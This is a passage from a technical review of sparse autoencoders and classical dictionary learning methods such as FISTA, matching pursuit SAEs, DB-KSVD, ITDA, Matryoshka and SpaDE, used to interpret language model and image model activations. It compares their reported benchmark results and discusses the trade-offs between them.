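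They searched with FISTA, which alternates between improving a code by gradient descent and setting its small entries to zero. With the true dictionary, a classifier using FISTA's codes was about 97% accurate on new combinations, for problems with 50 to 10,000 features. With an autoencoder's dictionary, replacing the encoder with FISTA made no meaningful difference, because many of the dictionary's atoms pointed in the wrong directions. In a small test, O'Neill and colleagues also found that search helped with the true dictionary but not with the learned one. DeepMind's gains in loss recovered are consistent with these results, since a search can reconstruct activations better without finding the right features.

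The encoder may still be partly responsible for a bad dictionary. During training, gradient descent adjusts the atoms to suit the encoder's codes, so bad codes can lead to bad atoms, which replacing the encoder afterwards doesn't fix. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore also tried classical dictionary learning, using FISTA to find the codes throughout training. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the MCC of this method rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples. More data didn't close the gap for the autoencoders.

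Classical dictionary learning also scaled poorly. It was clearly better than a linear probe for up to 500 features, with 92% accuracy on new combinations against the probe's 83%. But with 5,000 features it recovered them about as badly as the autoencoders did, and with 10,000 its MCC was only about 0.3. In these tests, better inference helped most on small problems, and neither approach could learn a good dictionary for the largest ones.

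On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 atoms, classifiers using the classical codes averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations. The classical codes beat the autoencoder's on every dataset, but by at most 2.2 percentage points. On the smaller Pythia-70M, they led by only 0.2 points. These datasets don't hold out known combinations of concepts, so they don't test the situation in which the autoencoder failed in the artificial experiments.

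### Matching pursuit inside the autoencoder

Another option is to use a better search during training and keep the rest of the autoencoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) does this with MP-SAE, an autoencoder that encodes by matching pursuit. It starts with the residual r = y − b, where b is a learned constant vector, and takes a chosen number of steps. At each step, it finds the atom dⱼ that best matches the residual and gives it the coefficient z = dⱼ · r.

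The method has no separate encoder weights because it encodes with the dictionary atoms themselves. Gradient descent trains the dictionary through all the steps, so the algorithm is "unrolled", with each step acting like one layer of a network. This lets the atoms adapt to the search, which they cannot do in inference-time optimisation.

When the atoms have unit length, each step of matching pursuit reduces the residual's squared length by exactly z² and leaves it at right angles to the atom just chosen. In the three-atom example, the squared length falls from 2 to 0.04 and then to 0.0144. As the number of steps grows without limit, the reconstruction approaches the best one possible with that dictionary. Users can therefore change the number of atoms after training and know that extra atoms won't increase the error, whereas TopK autoencoders often get worse when k differs from its training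 value. But these guarantees cover only the error, not whether the method picks the right atoms. In the example, the first pick was the one atom that wasn't used to make the activation.

Costa and colleagues designed MP-SAE for concepts that form a hierarchy. They assume that the direction for a general concept is at right angles to those for its more specific versions, while concepts at the same level may overlap. Subtracting the general concept first should make the specific one easier to find. They tested this on 20 artificial concepts, 11 general and nine specific. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders mixed specific concepts with the general concepts above them. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train their first latents to reconstruct activations without the rest, kept the levels separate but distorted the relations between concepts at the same level. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure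 unless concepts at the same level overlapped heavily.

MP-SAE also explained more variance than the other autoencoders at the same sparsity on four large vision models. Its atoms overlapped more with one another overall, but the ones it used together for a single image overlapped less. In CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space, most latents from ordinary autoencoders responded only to images or only to captions, while many of MP-SAE's responded to both. Costa and colleagues take this as evidence of shared concepts, though a latent can respond to both images and text without representing the same concept in each.

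In a companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, using ten atoms per image. As the dictionary grew, reconstruction error stopped falling for one-pass autoencoders but kept falling for MP-SAE. MP-SAE tended to pick an atom resembling a whole digit first, then add atoms for individual pen strokes. A better search may therefore make larger dictionaries more useful, at least for reconstruction.

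### Why better reconstruction hasn't helped on language models

In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), Chanin trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 300 million tokens. The MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders with the same L0, but they scored worse on sparse probing across more than 140 datasets, with either one or 16 latents, and much worse on absorption. Training took about 24 hours, compared with about two for an ordinary autoencoder. A simplified version with a fixed number of steps trained more than three times faster and reconstructed activations slightly better.

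The absorption result is surprising because MP-SAE was meant to handle hierarchies well. Chanin thinks that absorption lets an SAE reconstruct activations with fewer latents, and that a more flexible encoder uses this more effectively. Chanin trained only a few dictionaries and doesn't consider the comparison rigorous, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found the same combination of good reconstruction and poor features on artificial data. The pattern held when they varied how strongly features were correlated, how often they were active and how deep the hierarchies were.

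These results seem to conflict with the artificial tests in which better inference recovered more of the true codes. Dictionary size may explain the difference. O'Neill and colleagues mostly gave each method as many atoms as there were features, so a good search could find the right atom for every feature in an activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 4,096 atoms for 16,384 features because they expect dictionaries for language models to be too small as well. An activation then contains features that have no atom of their own, and a flexible search can reduce the error by approximating them with unrelated atoms. If this is right, larger dictionaries and better encoders would work best together, but nobody has yet tested this by varying both on the same data.

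Greedy selection may also be part of the problem, since matching pursuit never goes back to remove a bad early pick. The MLP encoder that did well on GPT-2 is neither greedy nor sequential. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) proposes an encoder that also avoids a long search. It applies a learned linear map to the activation and then scores all the atoms at once, as in the first step of matching pursuit. The encoder needs only one pass, but it never subtracts one atom's contribution before choosing the next, so it loses the error correction that gives matching pursuit its advantage in reconstruction.

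## K-SVD and matching pursuit run on large language models

Most experiments with better encoders still learned the atoms by gradient descent. K-SVD instead refits one atom at a time, but for years it was too slow to try on a language model. Two groups have now run classical methods on language models. One sped up K-SVD enough to train on millions of activations. The other kept the search for codes but used stored activations as the atoms instead of training them.

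### How K-SVD works

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) designed K-SVD as an extension of K-means clustering. K-means assigns each data point to its nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. This is an extreme case of sparse coding, in which each point uses one atom with a coefficient of 1. K-SVD lets each point use up to k atoms, with any coefficients.

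In each round, K-SVD first finds a code for every activation, for example by matching pursuit, and then goes through the atoms in turn. To update an atom dⱼ, it

1. finds the activations whose codes use dⱼ
2. subtracts the contributions of the other atoms from each of these activations, and puts the remainders side by side as the columns of a matrix E
3. replaces dⱼ with the unit vector u, and its coefficients with the list of numbers v, that minimise ‖E − uvᵀ‖²

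The product uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, so all its columns are multiples of a single vector. A singular value decomposition finds the best u and v directly.

Suppose two activations use the atom (1, 0), and subtracting their other atoms leaves (2, 1) and (1, 2). With coefficients of 2 and 1, the atom matches the first entry of each remainder but misses the second, for a squared error of 1² + 2² = 5. The best single direction for both is (0.71, 0.71), which lowers the error to 1 with a coefficient of 2.12 for each.

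Step 1 keeps the codes sparse, because an update that included every activation would give almost all of them a non-zero coefficient for dⱼ. Updating an atom this way never increases the error, but matching pursuit can increase it by finding a worse code than the one from the previous round, so K-SVD isn't guaranteed to converge. It did converge in all of Aharon and colleagues' experiments.

Each update also changes the coefficients, and the next atom's update uses the new ones. This speeds up convergence, but the atoms have to be updated one at a time. When Aharon and colleagues updated all the atoms at once, the algorithm needed more than four times as many rounds and found a worse dictionary.

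The original K-SVD tests were tiny by today's standards. One used 1,500 artificial signals in 20 dimensions to learn 50 atoms, and another used 11,000 image patches of 8 × 8 pixels to learn 441 atoms. According to Valentin and colleagues, later implementations reached only hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples. They estimate that a single round on 65,536 activations from Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 atoms and k = 20, would take ordinary K-SVD about 18 hours.

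### How DB-KSVD speeds it up

Valentin and colleagues made four changes to the algorithm and called the result DB-KSVD, for double-batch K-SVD.

DB-KSVD speeds up matching pursuit by computing a table of the inner products between all pairs of atoms in advance. In its simplest form, matching pursuit recomputes the residual's inner product with every atom after each pick. But subtracting c times dⱼ from the residual lowers its inner product with any atom dᵢ by c(dᵢ · dⱼ), so DB-KSVD can update these scores by subtracting c times column j of the table. In the earlier example with three atoms in a plane, the activation (1, 1) has scores of 1, 1.4 and 1. Matching pursuit picks d₂, whose inner products with the three atoms are 0.8, 1 and 0.6. Subtracting 1.4 times these gives new scores of −0.12, 0 and 0.16, so the next pick is d₃, as before.

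This removes most of the extra arithmetic of matching pursuit. For Gemma-2-2B and 16,384 atoms, the initial scores take about 38 million multiplications per activation, as many as a one-pass encoder needs, and each later round takes only about 16,000. The rounds still have to run one after another, and the algorithm has to recompute the table whenever the atoms change during training.

The table has an entry for every pair of atoms, which also limits the size of the dictionary. It takes up about a gigabyte for 16,384 atoms, and would take up about a thousand terabytes for the 16 million latents of OpenAI's largest autoencoder.

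The next change is to update many atoms at once. DB-KSVD shuffles the atoms and divides them into groups with one atom per processor thread, or 128 atoms per group in the main experiments. It updates all the atoms in a group using the same dictionary and codes, shares the results between threads, and moves on to the next group. Valentin and colleagues report that this compromise between updating atoms one at a time and updating them all together barely slowed convergence.

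The third change reduces the computation needed for each update. E has a column for every activation that uses the atom, so decomposing it takes more computation as the data grows. But u is also the main eigenvector of EEᵀ, which is a d × d matrix however many activations there are. In the example above, EEᵀ has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and its main eigenvector is (0.71, 0.71), the same direction as before. DB-KSVD uses an iterative method to compute only this eigenvector, then multiplies it by E to get the coefficients.

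Finally, DB-KSVD uses a new batch of activations in every round, much as gradient descent does. This saves memory, but it helped even when all the data fit in memory, because many rounds on small batches achieved more in the same time than a few rounds on the full dataset. The batches still have to be fairly large, typically 10 to 100 times the number of dimensions.

Valentin and colleagues report that a full run with 4,096 atoms and k = 20 takes about 8 minutes. The table lists about 4 minutes for the same case, which is the time for one round on their 128-thread machine multiplied by the 40 rounds of a full run. That machine was faster at this size than their GPU machine, whose timings give the 8 minutes.

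| Atoms | k | DB-KSVD | Ordinary K-SVD (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20 | 4 minutes | 30 days |
| 4,096 | 40 | 7 minutes | 46 days |
| 4,096 | 80 | 3.8 hours | 74 days |
| 16,384 | 20 | 11 minutes | 34 days |
| 16,384 | 40 | 14 minutes | 60 days |
| 16,384 | 80 | 28 minutes | 120 days |

The speed-up is about 10,000 times in the best case but only about 500 times with 4,096 atoms and k = 80. With that many atoms, the average atom appears in 1,280 of the 65,536 codes in a batch at k = 80, compared with 320 at k = 20. Valentin and colleagues think that handling the resulting wider matrices becomes the bottleneck.

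These results contradict Mudide and colleagues' unqualified claim in 2024 that K-SVD can't scale to large language models. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026), a paper on compressing the activations that a model stores while generating text, still rejects K-SVD as often "prohibitively expensive" at this scale. That objection no longer holds for dictionaries with thousands of atoms, though it does for those with millions. Besides the table of overlaps, a million atoms would need much larger batches, since at k = 32 each atom would appear in an average of only two codes out of 65,536.

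### Results on language models

Valentin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 atoms on 2.6 million activations each from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with k set to 20, 40 or 80. They compared these dictionaries with SAEBench's autoencoders on six measures: loss recovered, automated interpretability, absorption, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and RAVEL.

On Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD beat the ReLU autoencoder on everything except automated interpretability and one sparse probing result. It roughly matched newer autoencoders except on automated interpretability, where it was worse. Most of these trends also appeared with 16,384 atoms and on Pythia-160M, though the Pythia comparison had no RAVEL scores for autoencoders. With 16,384 atoms on Gemma, DB-KSVD had better absorption scores than almost all the autoencoders.

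The absorption result is hard to reconcile with Chanin's experiment on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, in which autoencoders that encode by matching pursuit had much worse absorption than ordinary ones. Both experiments used the same kind of search, so the search alone can't explain the difference. They differed in how they learned the atoms, in dictionary size and in the amount of training data (Chanin used about 32,000 latents and 300 million tokens). A dictionary may need long training before it learns to use fewer atoms through absorption. Koriagin and colleagues found worse absorption with more varied data at two of their four dictionary sizes, but neither experiment tests this explanation.

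The weak interpretability scores could come partly from negative coefficients. A ReLU autoencoder never produces them, but K-SVD can, and in a separate test on images about half of its coefficients were negative. An atom whose coefficient takes both signs represents one thing when the coefficient is positive and another when it is negative, so a single description may fit only half of the atom's uses.

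The overall match with newer autoencoders is still impressive for an algorithm from 2006. But Chanin found that most of SAEBench's measures barely distinguish between similar dictionaries, so the match doesn't prove that the dictionaries are equally good.

### Near-duplicate atoms

Valentin and colleagues offer another explanation for the low interpretability scores, based on coherence, which is the largest overlap between any two atoms. They measured each atom's overlap with its closest neighbour. In the dictionaries of 4,096 atoms, these overlaps were high, especially at low k, and a noticeable number of atoms were almost exact copies of another atom.

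When two atoms point in nearly the same direction, the code becomes ambiguous, because a tiny difference between activations can decide which atom matching pursuit picks. A description of one atom that fits both would then look wrong whenever matching pursuit picks the other. Such near-copies also bring the coherence close to 1, where the guarantee of a unique, recoverable code covers k = 1 at most.

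Even an ideal dictionary would have this guarantee in only some of the experiments. The coherence of m atoms in d dimensions is at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))), the Welch bound. For Gemma-2-2B, this limits k to 36 with 4,096 atoms and 26 with 16,384, so k = 20 is the only one of the three tested values that could qualify. For Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, the limit is about 15, so none of the tested values could qualify.

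To reduce the overlaps, Valentin and colleagues borrowed the Matryoshka structure from autoencoders, fitting a small group of atoms first and then larger groups to what was left. With 4,096 atoms, this lowered coherence substantially and improved scores for automated interpretability and absorption, but slightly lowered those for loss recovered and spurious correlation removal. With 16,384 atoms, plain DB-KSVD already had fairly low coherence, and the structure did not significantly improve interpretability. Both results fit the coherence explanation, but the structure changes more than coherence, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether interpretability improved because of better codes or better atoms.

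A more direct test would be to remove the copies and change nothing else. Aharon and colleagues recommended removing such copies in 2006. When two atoms were too similar, they replaced one with the data point that the dictionary represented worst, and found this very effective.

### Results on image models

Valentin and colleagues also tested DB-KSVD on DINOv2, a family of image models. They compared DB-KSVD with a TopK autoencoder of 4,096 latents, using one activation for each of about 1.3 million images. They encoded the images by matching pursuit for both methods, so the test compares only the atoms. This may put the autoencoder at a disadvantage, because it learned its atoms to work with its own encoder.

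Each table cell gives the autoencoder's score first and DB-KSVD's second. The small model has 384 dimensions and the base model has 768.

| Model | k | Explained variance | Probing with one atom | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16 | 0.749, 0.801 | 0.907, 0.833 | 0.781, 0.796 |
| Small | 32 | 0.812, 0.875 | 0.915, 0.851 | 0.723, 0.817 |
| Small | 64 | 0.866, 0.942 | 0.924, 0.861 | 0.694, 0.803 |
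| Base | 16 | 0.747, 0.765 | 0.924, 0.846 | 0.794, 0.804 |
| Base | 32 | 0.794, 0.817 | 0.932, 0.893 | 0.797, 0.802 |
| Base | 64 | 0.833, 0.874 | 0.942, 0.926 | 0.778, 0.803 |

DB-KSVD reconstructed the activations better in every case, and the gap was larger for the small model. This makes sense if the autoencoder's weakness is its one-pass encoder, which handles overlapping atoms badly, because 4,096 atoms must overlap more in 384 dimensions than in 768. The Gemma experiment used 4,096 atoms, less than twice the number of dimensions, so a search could help less.

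The autoencoder was better at detecting an image's class from a single atom, but the gap almost disappeared with five atoms per class. At k = 32 on the small model, for example, it shrank from 6.4 percentage points to 1.1. DB-KSVD seems to have captured the same information but spread it over more atoms, which is a drawback for anyone hoping to read one concept from each. Chanin's autoencoders with matching pursuit similarly had better reconstruction but worse probing results on Gemma.

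DB-KSVD's lead in interpretability is less certain. The score is the correlation between how strongly images activate an atom and how well they match the atom's description, as measured by CLIP, an image and text model. Half of the test images were among those that activated the atom most strongly, and the researchers tested only the 100 atoms whose coefficients varied most. The rest of the dictionary could be much harder to interpret. On the base model, the researchers noticed that the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the same dominant visual features, which may be why DB-KSVD's score hardly changed with k.

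### Whether both methods are near a limit

Valentin and colleagues suggest that the two methods' similar scores may mean that both are close to the theoretical limit for problems of this size. The Stanford AI Lab repeats the suggestion in its summary of the work. It is plausible, because an unrelated algorithm would probably not get similar scores if gradient descent were getting stuck on bad dictionaries.

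Some of their own results count against it. The Matryoshka structure improved absorption and interpretability with the number of atoms, k and the amount of data unchanged, so plain DB-KSVD can't have been at the limit on those measures. On the small image model with k = 64, the autoencoder explained 87% of the variance and DB-KSVD explained 94%, so the autoencoder had plenty of room to improve. No one has worked out the highest score a dictionary could get on SAEBench. Valentin and colleagues discuss mathematical limits on recovering the true atoms and codes, which these scores measure only indirectly.

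The two methods could also have similar scores because they make similar assumptions. Both treat an activation as a sum of a few fixed directions, and both choose the directions that reconstruct the data best. If some features are curved, or if the atoms that give the lowest error are the wrong ones, both methods will make the same mistakes. In that case, more data or a better algorithm for the same problem wouldn't help much, and researchers would have to change the assumptions or the objective. The results do show that, for dictionaries of a few thousand atoms, autoencoders trained by gradient descent aren't obviously much worse than K-SVD on these measures.

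### How much data each method used

In the SAEBench comparison, DB-KSVD was trained on 2.6 million activations and the autoencoders on 500 million, about 190 times as many. The autoencoders probably didn't need that many. Karvonen and colleagues scored ReLU and TopK autoencoders with 16,000 latents at several points in training and found that, on many measures, most of the improvement came in the first 50 million tokens. They caution that the slow gains after that could still matter, especially for larger dictionaries.

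Even 50 million is 19 times the 2.6 million activations that DB-KSVD used. But this doesn't show that K-SVD learns more from each activation, because an autoencoder trained on the same 2.6 million might also have done well. Karvonen and colleagues saved autoencoders after 5 million tokens, and those would make a much fairer comparison. Valentin and colleagues leave the question to future work.

DB-KSVD probably also used far less compute, mostly because it used fewer activations. With 16,384 atoms and k = 20, a rough count of the main matrix products gives about 150 million multiplications per activation for DB-KSVD, and about 190 million for each activation that a ReLU autoencoder of the same size trains on.

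More data might not have improved DB-KSVD. Valentin and colleagues tracked explained variance and relative error on held-out activations, and both had mostly stopped improving after about 1.3 million training activations. The plateau came at about the same point for 4,096 and 16,384 atoms and for every k. This is surprising because, in the theory they cite, the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of atoms, so the larger dictionary would need 16 times as many.

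That theory comes from Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, who proved a lower bound on the error of any dictionary learning algorithm, however much computation it uses. For n samples and m atoms in a space with many dimensions, their bound is approximately

E‖D̂ − D‖² ≥ m² / (1600 · SNR · n)

where D is the true dictionary, D̂ is the learned one and SNR is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. It applies once n is large enough, and it assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that every set of k atoms is equally likely, and that sparse combinations of atoms stay distinguishable. This version doesn't need the coefficients to be Gaussian.

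The bound doesn't conflict with the plateau, because the error on its left side is a sum over all the atoms. The number of samples needed grows as m² to keep that sum constant, but only as m to keep the average error per atom constant. For most purposes in interpretability, the average matters more.

The bound is also very weak at this scale. With 16,384 atoms, 2.6 million samples and equally strong signal and noise, it rules out only a total squared error below 0.06, while a single atom at right angles to the true one would contribute 2. So the bound doesn't show whether 2.6 million activations were enough. The known guarantees of success require many more samples. Jung and colleagues cite one, for noisy data with more atoms than dimensions, in which the required number of samples grows with the cube of the number of atoms.

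Most importantly, the bound concerns finding the true atoms, whereas the plateau was in reconstruction error.

Even so, the larger dictionary should have needed somewhat more data, and the design of DB-KSVD may explain why it seemed not to. Each round uses one new batch, so the amount of data increases with the number of rounds, and the plateau could simply mean that 20 rounds are enough. Each update also refits an atom entirely to the current batch, whereas gradient descent takes small steps that average over many batches. With 16,384 atoms and k = 20, a typical update fits a direction in 2,304 dimensions to about 80 activations. More batches of the same size wouldn't reduce the random error in that fit, but larger batches might. Testing this seems practical, since Valentin and colleagues timed batches of about a million activations and estimate that 40 rounds at k = 40 would take about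 3 hours for the smaller dictionary and 7 for the larger.

The small amount of data probably hurts DB-KSVD most on rare features. A feature that is active on one token in a million would appear two or three times in DB-KSVD's training data and about 500 times in the autoencoders'. It would also be missing from most batches, and in those rounds DB-KSVD could refit its atom to something else. SAEBench's tests of common concepts like professions and languages provide little evidence about such features.

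### Using stored activations as atoms

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, proposed a much simpler method that doesn't adjust its atoms. It starts with a small dictionary, such as a set of common activations, and goes through the training data once. For each activation, it finds a code by matching pursuit and measures the squared error of the reconstruction. If the error is above a chosen threshold τ, it scales the activation to unit length and adds it to the dictionary. A lower threshold produces a larger dictionary.

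Suppose the dictionary contains only (1, 0), each code can use one atom, and τ is 0.3. The activation (0.8, 0.6) has an error of 0.36, so ITDA adds it. The activation (0.6, 0.8) is close to this new atom and has an error of 0.08, so ITDA skips it. The activation (0, 1) has an error of 0.64 and becomes the third atom. If (0.6, 0.8) had come before (0.8, 0.6), ITDA would have added it and skipped the other. Leask and colleagues think the order of the data could matter a lot and suggest studying it.

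Dictionary learning usually aims to find atoms that each represent a single feature. ITDA's atoms are themselves activations, so if activations are sums of several features, each atom is too, and a code describes a new activation as a mixture of old ones. In one published example from Llama 3.1 70B, ITDA decomposes an activation from a patent for a camera system. The atoms with the largest coefficients come from texts about electronic imaging and electrical insulators, apparently because these texts share the patent's style. Another atom comes from a passage about pregnancy that, like the patent, contains the word "information".

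One advantage is that every atom is labeled with the text and token that produced it, though the label can mislead. For example, an atom produced by the token "a" in a text offering homework help responded to offers of help, especially to students, and not to the word "a".

ITDA also reached its best performance after 1.2 million tokens, about 1% of what the autoencoders used, and its training time fell in proportion. For GPT-2 small, training took 8 minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for an autoencoder. Using fewer tokens matters most for very large language models, where running the model to collect activations takes a lot of compute. Leask and colleagues trained ITDA dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on a consumer graphics card, using a million activations. At the time, the largest language model with openly available autoencoders had 27 billion parameters.

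There is little evidence about the quality of these two dictionaries. Leask and colleagues considered it too expensive to run SAEBench on models of this size. They describe three of the 17,939 atoms for the 70B model and say they cherry-picked these three. One is the homework atom, another is for the word "How", and the third is for expressions of surprise. These examples show that the method can find interpretable atoms in a large model, but not how often it does.

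On smaller models, where Leask and colleagues could measure the loss, the results were mixed. ITDA generally did better than ReLU autoencoders on two Pythia models but worse than TopK ones. On Gemma-2-2B it was substantially worse than the autoencoders. They don't recommend ITDA as a general replacement, but suggest it for cases where training autoencoders would take too much compute. Because ITDA had already reached its best performance at 1.2 million tokens, more data would not have closed the gap on Gemma. A larger dictionary might have, and they argue that ITDA needs little enough compute to make larger dictionaries practical, though they note that dictionary size also affects interpretability.

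ITDA's labels also let researchers compare different language models, which is difficult with autoencoders because each model has its own activation space. Researchers can compare two ITDA dictionaries built from the same texts by counting the text and token pairs they share. Leask and colleagues tested this on copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points, by trying to match each layer of one copy to the same layer of another. ITDA was right 88% of the time for GPT-2 small and 89% for GPT-2 medium. The best existing method they tested, which compares activations with those of a fixed random set of inputs, scored 87% and 78%.

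## Building assumptions about concepts into the method

K-SVD and the standard sparse autoencoder treat concepts as a list of directions, none more general than another. Some newer methods assume more about how concepts relate or what shape they have. If Sutton's pattern held here, such assumptions would help small dictionaries more than large ones.

### Nested dictionaries

Suppose the concepts "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions a and d, each of length 1. A text about a cat has the activation a, and a text about a dog has a + d. An autoencoder with two latents could learn a and d and use both for dog texts, or it could learn a and (a + d)/√2 and use only the second for dog texts. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. But for each dog text, the second dictionary needs one active latent instead of two, and its coefficients sum to 1.41 instead of 2, so a sparsity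 penalty favours it. The animal latent then stays inactive on dog texts, which is called feature absorption. A larger dictionary has room for more of these specific latents, and each can create another exception where the general latent stays inactive.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to remove this incentive by training several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, where mₙ is the full dictionary. The autoencoder encodes each activation once, then makes one reconstruction per size, ŷₘ, using only the first m latents. The loss is

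Σₘ ‖y − ŷₘ‖² + αL_aux

where L_aux is OpenAI's extra term for reviving dead latents. In the example, let the sizes be 1 and 2, with the animal latent first. The errors for a dog text are then:

| Dictionary | Active latents | Error with first latent only | Error with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, dog | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Animal except dog, combined atom | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The full dictionary has the same error whether or not the animal latent stays active for dogs, but the smaller one has lower error if it does. Nesting also introduces a small distortion. If one animal text in ten is about a dog, the single atom with the lowest average error tilts about 6 degrees from a towards d. The full dictionary's loss counteracts this tilt.

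Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea on 20 artificial features arranged in a tree. In an ordinary autoencoder, a parent's latent stopped activating when one of its children was active, while in the Matryoshka version it stayed active. They also found absorption in a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent activated on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the closest equivalent did not activate on "Lily", because a separate latent for that name did so instead. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" and another for female words that still activated on the name.

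### What nesting gains and costs

The main experiment used an autoencoder with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with five nested sizes starting at 2,048. The table compares it with a BatchTopK autoencoder. BatchTopK is a form of TopK in which k is an average over many tokens. Both autoencoders used 40 latents per activation.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
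| Latents needed to detect a first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Absorption almost disappeared, but explained variance fell by two percentage points and training took about 50% longer. Some loss of reconstruction is inevitable, because an animal latent that is active on every dog text takes up part of the budget of 40 active latents. Koriagin and colleagues gained roughly the same two points by doubling a dictionary from 32,000 to 64,000 latents. With more active latents, the Matryoshka reconstructions disturbed Gemma's predictions no more than BatchTopK's did.

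The number of nested sizes controls this trade-off. With three sizes instead of five, the autoencoder recovered more of the loss but had more absorption. With ten, it had slightly less absorption than with five, but it recovered much less of the loss and scored much worse on automated interpretability.

The gains don't extend to automated interpretability scores, which were about the same for Matryoshka and BatchTopK latents. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compared nesting with a simpler way to get dictionaries of several sizes, which is to train one ordinary TopK autoencoder, rank its latents by mean squared activation and keep only the top ones. The Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructed activations better at every size, but the pruned one had more interpretable latents. Peter and Søgaard trained both on activations from an early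 layer, using only 50 million tokens.

Bussmann and colleagues also found no clear benefit from nesting on the chess model, where researchers can check latents against the board. This may be because the chess properties don't form a hierarchy. A knight on one square is not a special case of a piece on another, so nesting would help little.

### Whether the advantage grows with dictionary size

Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents in SAEBench. As the dictionaries grew, the scores changed as follows:

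| Measure | Most architectures | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Better |
| Absorption | Worse | Slightly worse |
| Spurious correlation removal | Worse | Generally better |

The design's advantage therefore grew with scale, the opposite of Sutton's pattern. Karvonen and colleagues think that ordinary autoencoders use extra latents to split concepts into finer pieces, while nesting preserves the general concepts. The decline in spurious correlation removal persisted when they removed numbers of latents other than 20, which suggests that it did not occur only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a large dictionary. The exception was ReLU autoencoders, whose scores on this test rose between 16,000 and 65,000 latents but remained the lowest of any type.

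Matryoshka's advantage often disappeared when autoencoders used more than 200 latents per activation, and Matryoshka had no lead on spurious correlation removal in the smaller Pythia-160M. Gemma Scope's dictionaries, with up to a million latents, kept getting worse on absorption and spurious correlation removal as they grew. But none of them is a Matryoshka autoencoder, so they don't show whether Matryoshka's lead would last at that size.

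Chanin's audit also weakens the evidence from spurious correlation removal. Chanin used artificial data to compare scores on this test with MCC, which measures how well an autoencoder recovers the true atoms. The rank correlation was positive when ten latents were removed but −0.31 with 50, and SAEBench mainly reports results for 20. Targeted probe perturbation, another test on which Matryoshka autoencoders scored highest, had no correlation with MCC at ten latents. With 50 or more, its scores fell during training for every autoencoder Chanin tested. The four variants that Chanin found hard to tell apart were Matryoshka autoencoders with different numbers of nested sizes, so SAEBench offers little help in choosing that number.

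Results on artificial data give better support for the design itself. Matryoshka autoencoders reached an F1 of 0.88 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, the highest of the five types, and kept their lead when the depth of the hierarchies changed. But about two thirds of the artificial features belonged to a hierarchy, which suits a method that assumes one. All the dictionaries in that comparison had 4,096 latents, so the claim that the advantage grows with dictionary size depends mostly on the absorption scores.

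Nesting may not be the only way to reduce absorption. In SAEBench, absorption also fell when autoencoders used more latents per activation, and Peng and colleagues found that raising this number, k, along with dictionary size preserved general features. Valentin and colleagues' K-SVD dictionaries of 16,384 atoms had low absorption with or without nesting. Bussmann and colleagues held k equal across methods, which is fair for comparing architectures but doesn't test whether an ordinary autoencoder with a larger k would do as well.

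### The geometry an encoder assumes

Matryoshka autoencoders change the loss but keep the usual encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every encoder already assumes a particular geometry of concepts and misses concepts that don't fit it.

The argument starts from a latent's receptive field, the set of activations for which it is active. For a ReLU latent, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. The Quebec activation in the three-atom example breaks this assumption. TopK latents compete with one another, so their receptive fields depend on angles and are more flexible. But TopK uses k latents for every activation, which assumes that all concepts need the same number of dimensions.

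Hindupur and colleagues tested both predictions on artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points. In two dimensions, the best ReLU latents detected a cluster perfectly (an F1 of 1) when a flat boundary could separate it from the rest, but their F1 never exceeded 0.5 when no flat boundary could. In 128 dimensions, the clusters varied along different numbers of directions, from 6 to 126. TopK autoencoders explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than its number of directions, whereas ReLU autoencoders used more latents for clusters that varied along more directions.

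More data won't change the shape of a ReLU latent's receptive field. A larger dictionary can use several latents to cover a concept that doesn't fit that shape, but then no single latent represents the concept.

To fit both kinds of concept, Hindupur and colleagues propose an encoder called SpaDE, based on distances. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, which is a point in activation space, and the code for an activation y is

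x = sparsemax(s), with sᵢ = −λ‖y − wᵢ‖²

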